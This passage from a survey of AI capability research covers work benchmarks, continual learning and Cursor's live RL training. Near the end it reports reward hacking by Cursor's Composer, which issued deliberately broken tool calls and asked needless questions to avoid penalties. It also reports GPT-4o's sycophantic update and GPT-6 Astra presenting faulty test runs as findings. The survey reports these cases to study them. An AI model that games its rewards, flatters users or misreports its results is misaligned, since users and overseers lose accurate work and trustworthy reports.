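| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Share of an employee's criteria met | 65% for the best two models |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Employee standard met | None of six models |

### Why the scores disagree

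Some of the disagreement comes from how success is counted. Epoch AI's 65% is a share of criteria, while an employer usually needs all the important ones to be met. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all ten rises steeply as that probability increases.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
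| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so a model would complete somewhat more tasks than this. The pattern would still explain how Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase while fully solving only 3% of its tasks. It also suggests that models may suddenly start doing acceptable work, since a model that improves from 65% to 80% on each criterion would still fail most tasks, while one that improves from 90% to 99% would go from failing most to passing most. Hong and colleagues expect this to happen one task at a time. They have already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that models master keeps the test hard, but the remaining score then understates progress.

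The benchmarks also test different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks end in documents and slide decks, which leading models produce fluently, while many Index projects require 3D design, audio or video. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval, the Index and Mercor's APEX-Agents, and finds that all three use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but say that even high scores would not imply that a model could take over a whole digital profession. Epoch AI's tasks depend more on judgement and on knowing how a particular organisation works.

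Benchmark makers also disagree about which jobs to sample. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, law and finance. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields, and when it was released on 2 November, the best model scored 12%. This does not contradict GDPval's result, because a model can score low on the hardest work in a field and high on its everyday documents.

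Practice on the benchmark may explain why GDPval's public scores are so high. Mercor tested five models on the public tasks and on its own private extension. Fable 5 had the lowest public score, at 78.6%, but the highest private score, at 65.3%. Grok 4.6 had the highest public score, at 86.0%, and dropped to 61.8% on the private tasks. If the private tasks were merely harder, all the scores would probably drop without changing the order this much. This suggests that some developers have trained their models on tasks closer to the public set. However, Mercor sells training data and evaluation, so it benefits if people conclude that public benchmarks are unreliable.

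Finally, researchers give the agents different amounts of help. For the July Index results, the agents worked in a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second AI agent criticised each result as a demanding client might, and the first then revised it. Epoch AI's models had one attempt and no human help. Some of the rejected work might become acceptable after a round of comments from an editor, which Epoch AI's staff presumably get.

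### Whether the gap is shrinking

The gap between simulated and real work shrinks only if the same models gain more on real work than on simulated work. In mid-2026 HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the Index had barely moved from its launch score of 2.5%, but by July the best result was more than six times that score. This rise does not by itself show that the gap is shrinking, because simulated scores have risen as well.

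Results for three models allow a rough test. Toloka measured how often the models reliably solved tasks in its simulated businesses, and Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports their APEX-Agents scores.

| Model | Toloka's simulated businesses | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | Index score as a share of Toloka's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 47% | 38.4% | 6.3% | 13% |
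| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 8.3% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 45.0% | 15.8% | 27% |

The gap between Toloka's score and the Index hardly changed in percentage points, from 41 for GPT-5.5 to 42 for Fable 5. But the ratio of successes to failures grew 2.8-fold on the Index and only 1.5-fold in Toloka's simulations, so by that measure the gap between simulated and real work narrowed substantially. The ratio is more informative here because a model that completes few real projects has to improve a great deal to gain ten points.

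The evidence is weak, though, because the models appeared within a few months of one another, two of the three come from the same company, and the simulated tasks are not copies of the freelance projects. The longer history of the Index is also hard to interpret because the Center for AI Safety gave the three newest models stronger supporting software than earlier ones had, which accounts for part of the rise since October 2025. Before that change, the best published result was 4.2%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

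In programming, METR found some evidence that the gap was growing. Quality as judged by maintainers may have improved more slowly than test scores, though METR considered this finding weaker than its main one. GDPval results, however, suggest that the gap narrowed slightly. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the public score rose from 84.5% to 85.6% and Mercor's private score rose from 58.9% to 62.9%, which reduced the difference from 25.6 points to 22.7.

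By the strictest measure, the latest models still show a wide gap between simulated and real work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Fable 5.2 completed nearly 70% of ORGWorld's simulated workdays. But Astra did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard in October, and Fable 5.2 did not meet it in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence for intellectual work on a computer and writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. That would also make them harder to train away in a simulation, because a developer must be able to describe a failure before writing a grader that detects it.

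## 2025 to 2026: learning on the job, from the argument to the first tests

A good new employee can usually work out what is wrong with their work when a manager sends it back without being able to say exactly. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, argued in June 2025 that AI models lack this ability, and that this limits their usefulness more than any shortage of intelligence. He wrote that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). A released model does none of this from one session to the next, because its weights don't change after release.

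Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to help produce his podcast. He asked models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post online and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated them five out of ten, although these are short language tasks that should suit a language model. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing what he and the audience liked, without anyone building a practice environment for each part of the job.

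Patel compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by allowing each student only one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes detailed instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. That student fails too, so the teacher improves the instructions. No child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, and Patel thought rewriting a model's prompt was much the same.

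He accepted that models learn within a session. Once he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summarising the session did not solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

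In the essay, Patel also disagreed with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because more data would make models better at individual tasks but they still could not build up context at a particular firm.

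Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. An AI video editor, for example, would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add such learning to existing models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. Once AI could learn this way, he expected rapid progress, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in different jobs.

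### Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted that better environments would speed up progress, agreed with much of the essay but thought that RL could become more like human learning. In his view, people at work learn mostly by noticing, from a colleague's comment or their own judgement, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. He compared this to an RL update. Models do it worse because they are less reliable at checking their own work, especially when training rewards them for fooling the check, and because they learn less from each experience. He considered both differences of degree, and models were improving on both.

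He also thought Patel's podcast tasks were a poor guide to the wider problem. Some further training on examples, with a little RL, would probably handle them, but nobody had turned that into an easy product. He argued that models were failing at most useful work for other reasons, and that they could not match a person given three hours when programming on their own. The programming claim is out of date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years, provided the work is easy to check and needs few new ideas. As these other obstacles disappear, the inability to learn on the job becomes a more likely explanation for the remaining failures.

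Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model matched human sample efficiency, learning as much as a person from each experience with the same amount of computation, such a run would quickly produce something far beyond any human. Since nothing like that has happened, he concluded that models must learn less from each experience or need more computation for it. He expected labs to compensate with large numbers of practice environments and with lessons that a model learns once and every copy then uses. He also expected them to automate AI research before matching the best human learners.

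Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He agreed with Patel about most other things. He expected AI to surpass the best human programmers first and then speed up the search for new algorithms. An invention due in 2032 at the ordinary pace would then come in 2028. His forecast depends on how much automated research would speed up AI progress, which IFP found researchers understand poorly.

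Kokotajlo's forecast puts AI research first, but it also includes training on data from real work. In *AI 2027*, his project's scenario, a lab trains its model further every week, and eventually every day, using more and more records from actual jobs. Automated researchers soon replace this clumsy method with better ones.

Researchers at the leading companies were divided too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Patel (2025) then noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that labs were paying a supply chain of companies to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if a model that learned like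 a person were close, because such a model could pick up Excel at work.

Greenblatt's comments suggest an answer. A lab that expects to automate AI research before its models match human sample efficiency has good reason to spend heavily on teaching them skills now, since those skills could help it build a more sample-efficient learner. The spending therefore shows that labs lack such a learner today, but it is weak evidence about how soon they will have one.

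### Two places to keep what a model learns

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, express continual learning as a single equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is its external memory, such as notes, rules or skills that the surrounding software stores and retrieves for later work. The experience, e, includes records of what the model did and any scores or corrections it received. The procedure U turns experience into new weights, new memory or both, and n counts the updates. The aim is for the model to do better at later work while keeping useful earlier abilities.

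Suppose an agent reconciling invoices misses a double payment and the boss points it out. The boss's comment is part of e. In the memory route, the software adds a note such as "check whether this supplier has billed the same amount twice", and θ stays the same. In the weight route, the training software changes θ so that the model is more likely to check even without a note. A system can also do both. The sessions Patel described changed neither θ nor any lasting s, so his corrections disappeared.

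*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends the memory route as a fallback. It argues that attempts to update weights during use usually damage earlier abilities or achieve very little, but that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could work almost as if the model were learning on the job. Patel's saxophone example is an objection to this, and it is strongest when whoever reads the notes lacks the basic skill. A professional saxophonist can learn from a page of notes how a particular band likes to play a song, and many things an accountant learns at a new firm are similar.

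### Lessons in a notebook

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested the memory route on simulated customer service at a bank. They work at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 policy documents for the bank's rules and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends in the correct state.

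The agent attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds, starting a new conversation for each attempt. After each conversation, it wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. Under the verdict condition, the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do. Under the correction condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent without memory could search the same policy documents but kept nothing between conversations.

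| Model | What it could use | Average success | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Own rules, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Own rules, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Rules written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Own rules, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
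| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rules written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Most of the difference came from the 84 tasks that the model never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only five with verdicts. After a failure, an agent given only a verdict still has to find the right answer itself. But once the agent had solved a task, it solved it again in the next round 88% of the time with verdicts and only 65% with corrections.

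Because the same 97 tasks kept returning, one objection is that the memory just stored answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent stored rules about situations, that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, and that another model could use the rules. This shows that the rules contained knowledge of the tasks, but not that they helped with new ones, since the second model faced the same 97.

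The results of the first round suggest that they did not. By its end, the agent had rules from dozens of other customers' problems, yet it did no better than an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. A human employee who has dealt with 90 customers would normally handle the 91st better, but the agent showed no such improvement. The study does show that an agent can learn to handle recurring cases, which make up much of customer service. However, the feedback was always correct and immediate, which a real bank could not guarantee.

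Notes can make an agent worse. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, gave a coding agent nine kinds of repair to make, one kind at a time. After each batch, the agent proposed a short instruction and kept it only if tests showed that it helped with that kind of repair. When the agent used its instructions for every kind of repair, it scored 0.713 on average, below the 0.775 of an agent that learned nothing. Using each instruction only for the kind of repair that produced it raised the score to 0.816. But the benchmark labelled each program with its kind of repair, and an office agent would have to work out for itself whether a rule about one supplier applied to another.

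### Changing the weights

Updating a model's weights is closer to how a saxophonist learns, because practice changes the player rather than the instructions. The main difficulty with updating weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which later training causes a large loss of earlier abilities. This happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Researchers described the problem in 1989.

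A network with only two weights, a and b, can illustrate this. Suppose the network computes its answer for domestic invoices as a + b and its answer for foreign invoices as a alone, and the correct answers are 4 and 1. Starting with both weights at zero, training on domestic invoices raises each to 2. Training on foreign invoices alone then lowers a to 1 but leaves b at 2, because b has no effect on the answer for foreign invoices. The network's answer for domestic invoices is now 3 instead of 4. The weights a = 1 and b = 3 would get both answers right, but training on foreign invoices alone cannot raise b.

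Replay is the simplest remedy. The training software mixes some old examples with the new ones, and the domestic invoices then raise b to 3. Other methods limit changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) combined replay with additional weights in a system that trains a model while people use it. They could not use GRPO, which needs several rollouts of the same task, because in real use a situation happens once and nobody can reset it. Instead, they tried three methods that can learn from a single rollout. To learn more from each rollout, the system stores it and trains on it repeatedly before discarding it.

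A stored rollout becomes less useful as it ages, because an earlier version of the model produced it and the current version might no longer act that way. The software adjusts the size of each update for this difference and caps the adjustment. With REINFORCE++, one of the three methods, results improved as the storage time rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. A company with only a few experiences to learn from therefore cannot reuse them indefinitely.

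The test required a model with 8 billion parameters to follow complicated rules while a second model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as the 8-billion-parameter model improved. The 100 scenarios came in five successive batches. The table shows the final success rate across all the batches and how far, on average, the model's score on an earlier batch had fallen from its best by the end.

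| Method | Final success | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | none |
| Earlier examples placed in the prompt | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 4.2 |

SDPO did best by a wide margin. It learns from written feedback, while the other two methods that update weights learn only from a score, and it could also reuse rollouts for up to 50 updates. As in the bank test, models learned far more from feedback that explained the problem than from a pass or fail. Patel's complaint was that users could not give a model such feedback in a lasting form, so this result is encouraging for learning through weight updates.

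The result is still a long way from learning a job. All 100 scenarios involved one narrow skill, and Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same type, not on other skills an employer would care about, such as arithmetic or writing e-mails. Tablan and colleagues also mention that each change to the weights requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing. A bad lesson is harder to find and delete in several billion weights than in an agent's notes, which a manager can read and edit.

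### Whether the tests measure learning

The *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, is the largest of the new tests. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels, which are successive assignments in the same job. In one task, a chip engineer compares an old processor design with a newer version and lists the bug fixes, uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares them for a security review, and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and the levels it does not reach count as failures. It can keep notes throughout the test, but its weights do not change.

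Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and agent software, none with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models. They ran the exam once with one attempt per level and once with a second attempt after feedback naming the category of the mistake. The median gain from feedback and the retry was 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt and 47.7% with two. With two attempts, it passed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks.

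An agent that never learned anything could produce almost the same figures, though they sound like evidence of poor learning. The table compares Opus 5, in the run with a second attempt, with an imaginary agent that always has a 75% chance of passing its current assignment, whatever has happened before.

| Tasks passed up to | Claude Opus 5 | Agent that never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 85.8% | 75.0% |
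| Level 2 | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Level 3 | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Level 4 | 33.3% | 31.6% |
| Level 5 | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Share of all levels passed | 47.7% | 45.8% |

Opus 5 may still have learned something despite the match, because later levels have more criteria and a steady pass rate may hide some improvement. But the match does show that the headline scores cannot separate learning from ordinary ability. The 5.3-point gain also combines two effects, that of feedback and that of a second try. Zhao and colleagues say that isolating what agents retain would require another run with the agent's memory reset before each task.

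Grading adds some uncertainty. An agent must meet every criterion to pass a level, and levels have 27 criteria on average. The judging model agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria. If the disagreements fell at random, more than half of all levels would contain at least one, so the judge may have wrongly passed or failed some work.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, made the missing comparison. They run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start every time. They define the gain as

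gain = (score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (maximum score − score from a fresh start)

A system that scores 40% from a fresh start and 55% with experience has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 15 of the 60 points it could have gained. The tasks come from six fields, and each contains something an agent can only find out by doing the work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with misleading table names, and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

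The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 given its whole history, had a gain of 25.4%. The newer and larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with the same setup, so a more capable model was not necessarily a better learner. Agents improved clearly at forecasting sales but learned almost nothing from a series of disease studies, where misleading correlations confused them. They also often failed to correct early mistakes after feedback had revealed them.

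Keeping the full record usually worked at least as well as using software that condensed it. With GPT-5.4, the full record gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad and 8.6% for a system that maintained a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. One memory system, Mem0, matched the full record. These results support Patel's remark that summaries lose the reasons behind a decision. But a full record eventually becomes too long for the model to read, and these tests involved tens of problems rather than months of work.

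A third test, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), compared models with people on 20 new text games. The games' hidden rules contradict common sense, so that knowledge from pretraining would be of little use. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially over its attempts when it could use its records of earlier ones, but did not improve when it kept nothing from them, which is good evidence that it was learning.

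Of the models that Li and colleagues ran in the same agent software, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score across the games, at 80.1, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 76.2. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The best student in each game averaged 84.3 and the top five averaged 75.1, so Opus 5.5 scored above the top-five average but below the average for the best students. Students changed strategy more often than the models did, and after a bad attempt they reached a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the models. The models were better at long sequences of steps and exact calculation.

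Patel's claim that models cannot learn from their mistakes is therefore too strong for 2026, at least over a few attempts at a small game. His point about carrying lessons to new situations has more support. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layouts but kept the rules, several models learned much more slowly. Some kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. Opus 5 learned only slightly more slowly, and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow down. The games did not test whether a model would still remember a client's preferences after six months.

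### Sutton's argument that the world is too big

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, has a more basic reason to think models must keep learning. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that people become useful in a job by encountering the particulars of their own part of the world, such as what their clients like rather than what the average person likes. No training before release could include all such details, so he believes an agent has to learn them as it goes, and that what it learns should go into the weights.

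His former student Khurram Javed set out the underlying idea, the big world hypothesis, in a talk described by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. For many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best action for every situation and must approximate. The world also keeps changing, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, so an approximation that works now may fail later.

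Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) address the objection that labs will simply build larger models. Earlier formal versions of the hypothesis imposed a limit on the agent's size, which could seem arbitrary. In their version, the agent is constrained whatever its capacity because it is part of the environment it is trying to understand.

If Sutton is right, no collection of simulated workplaces can complete an agent's training, because a simulator is also much smaller than the world. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports that Sutton and Javed regard synthetic data as "a big mistake" and that Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they too have a commercial interest in their position.

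Sutton goes further than Patel, who thinks pretrained language models could be a starting point for learning on the job. Sutton objects that such models have no goal in the world and so no way to tell a right action from a wrong one. He also says that in the history of AI, researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it and lost to those whose methods relied on experience and computing power. OpenAI's Minecraft experiment is evidence against him on this point, because the agent that first imitated people succeeded and the one that began with random weights did not.

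The big world hypothesis gives good reason to expect that learning after release will always be useful. It does not establish that the learning must happen in the weights, since an agent can also learn about its particular part of the world by reading a firm's files and keeping notes. It also does not establish how much of any job depends on local details. Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work included failures of both local knowledge and general judgement. GPT-6 Astra presented its own faulty test runs as a finding, which a lab could train a model not to do before release, without access to Epoch AI's office. Claude Fable 5.1 missed the house style, which a model has to learn from Epoch AI.

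## 2025 to 2026: training on live use across many customers

A company whose product runs at thousands of firms can train one model on the reactions of all its users and send the improved model back to everyone, whereas an agent that keeps notes on one bank's customers gets better only at serving that bank. The company behind the AI coding tool Cursor has published detailed accounts of training on its users' reactions, first for a feature that suggests the next few lines of code and then for an agent that carries out whole programming tasks.

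### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company collects a huge amount of feedback without paying anyone for it.

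Wrong suggestions distract people, and often no model could predict what the programmer will do next, so a good model has to learn when to show nothing. Parth Thakkar, who studied GitHub's rival tool Copilot, found in 2022 that a separate small model made this decision. That model calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to make that decision, so they trained it with RL.

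In the simplified version they describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of +0.15 and one with a 10% chance has −0.15, so the model scores best by showing the first and withholding the second. Engineers can move the threshold for showing a suggestion by changing the rewards. The real formula also depends on a suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

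GRPO does not suit live use, where each situation occurs only once, so Cursor's method makes each suggestion more or less likely according to the reward it received. The calculation is valid only for suggestions that the current model produced, so the engineers had to release each updated version to get fresh data. Each training step therefore included a release and took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before (Cursor does not give the rate), rejections would have dropped from 70 to about 49. That makes the tool more pleasant to use, but it is weak evidence that live training taught the model to write better code.

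RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt by developers of RL software to reproduce the method. On a ten-point scale, training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model about 20 times its size scored 6.5. RLinf did not have many users, so another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the suggestions in their place, both during training and in the final test. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what DeepSeek-V3.1 tends to score highly. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn from one attempt per situation, but it did not test how real programmers react.

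### Five hours from reaction to release

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its agent that reads a project's files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the agent's computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs it. A model that plays the programmer introduces errors of its own. Training on live use removes this source of error, one of the main causes of the fidelity gap, because the programmers are real.

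Suppose a programmer asks Composer to add a date filter to a sales report, and it edits three files. The programmer keeps two of the edits, undoes the third and writes that it broke the export function. Cursor's loop would handle this as follows:

1. Software in the editor records the interaction, along with billions of tokens of other people's use of the same version.
2. Cursor's data systems turn the reactions into rewards. The kept edits would probably count in the agent's favour, and the undone edit and the complaint against it, though Cursor has not published its formula.
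3. The training software calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new version.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to people who let the tool choose a model for them.

The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five new versions a day. Most of the data therefore comes from the current version or one very close to it. A programmer may undo an edit because it was wrong or because their plans changed, so the signal is still noisy and Cursor needs large batches of interactions to make progress.

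GitHub also uses developers' reactions, but more slowly. For one of its features, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, runs them on prepared test cases, has its own and Microsoft's engineers work with them, and then tests the best on a small share of real requests. Its engineers adjust the training data and methods in response to feedback, whereas Cursor uses rewards to update the model's weights directly. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the acceptance rate for its code suggestions rose 12% and that users accepted and kept 20% more characters.

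### How much Composer improved

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one. The table applies the reported changes to invented starting values because Cursor did not publish the real ones. It treats each percentage as a relative change.

| Measure | Reported change | Before (invented) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% | 80 in 100 | about 82 in 100 |
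| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 10 in 100 | 9.7 in 100 |
| Time spent waiting | −10.3% | 30 seconds | about 27 seconds |

A user might notice the shorter wait but not the other two changes. At these starting rates, a standard sample-size formula requires about 7,700 edits in each group to detect the first of those two reliably, and about 147,000 interactions to detect the second. A firm with a few hundred employees would struggle to tell such an improvement from chance.

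Small gains could add up quickly if Cursor made one every few days, but it did not say how many cycles the test covered. Composer's larger advances came from other kinds of training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages: further pretraining, mostly on code, and then RL in simulations of Cursor sessions. Cursor had earlier increased RL more than twentyfold to make Composer 1.5. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, Cursor wrote that each increase in computing had produced meaningfully better models, and that a shortage of computing was holding it back. Cursor has one of the largest known collections of data on real programming work, so it would naturally find something else scarce. Still, having that data did not remove its need for more computing.

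Live use also helps Cursor indirectly, by showing which tasks to simulate. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor's practice problems reflect the most common uses of the tool. Cursor also built a benchmark from its own engineers' sessions. The typical task in it requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, but the typical request is only about a third as long as the shortest typical request in the public ones. Records of real work helped Cursor avoid the overly tidy instructions that made Turing's calendar agents look so capable.

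### Two ways around the reward

Composer also learned to exploit the live reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing formatted instructions called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any interaction with an invalid call. Composer then learned to avoid the penalty for failure by deliberately issuing broken calls on tasks it would probably fail.

A simplified example shows how training could produce this. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call is discarded and earns nothing. Training makes honest attempts less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of the agent's attempts. Cursor removed this incentive by counting broken calls as failures. Sergio Paniego handled timeouts in his painting experiment by leaving out the affected attempts,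 which carries the same risk if the model can write code slow enough to cause a timeout.

The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it lost nothing for code it did not write. Asking is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward did not discourage increasingly frequent questions, and the share of interactions with an edit began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The Tab model's simplified formula also gives zero for showing nothing, but withholding a suggestion has little effect on the user, whereas a needless question from an agent can leave a delegated task untouched until the user comes back.

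Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit every step from data collection to the reward. But they also think it is harder to get away with, because cheating in a simulation just raises the score, while real users object and their objections serve as bug reports. Users can object only to hacks they notice, however. A programmer in a hurry may keep an edit without reading it, and a fix can pass its tests and still be poor, as METR's maintainers found. Jackson and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a higher reward means a better model on the condition that the reward captures what users want.

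### When users liked the wrong thing

That condition failed for OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control.

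A hypothetical example shows how a modest shift in weights can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher total when approval makes up less than 40% of the reward. Above 40%, training favours the flattering reply, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's prepared tests of the update generally looked good before release, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. An A/B test that measures approval is unlikely to expose a model that has learned to win approval at the expense of other things. The same caution applies to Composer's results if Cursor built its rewards from the user reactions it later measured, though whether code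 stays in a project is a better guide than whether someone enjoyed an answer.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but a company that waits to observe it loses much of the speed that makes live training attractive.

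### Many copies, one model

Cursor pools reactions to a single product. Dwarkesh Patel has described a much wider version, in which copies of a model work in many different jobs, learn from each, and pass what they learn to a central model. He calls the rapid progress this might cause a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion." His essay of December 2025, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, credits the researcher Beren Millidge with one way this could work. In Millidge's version, agents bring back lessons from their jobs, and the central model periodically trains on all the lessons together. Each agent could be a specialist that combines a shared reasoning ability with the knowledge its job requires.

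Patel expects that once AI reaches human level, most further improvement will come from experience at work, as it does for people, rather than from automated AI research. In one working day, 10,000 copies pooling their experience would gather as much as one person does in a 40-year career.

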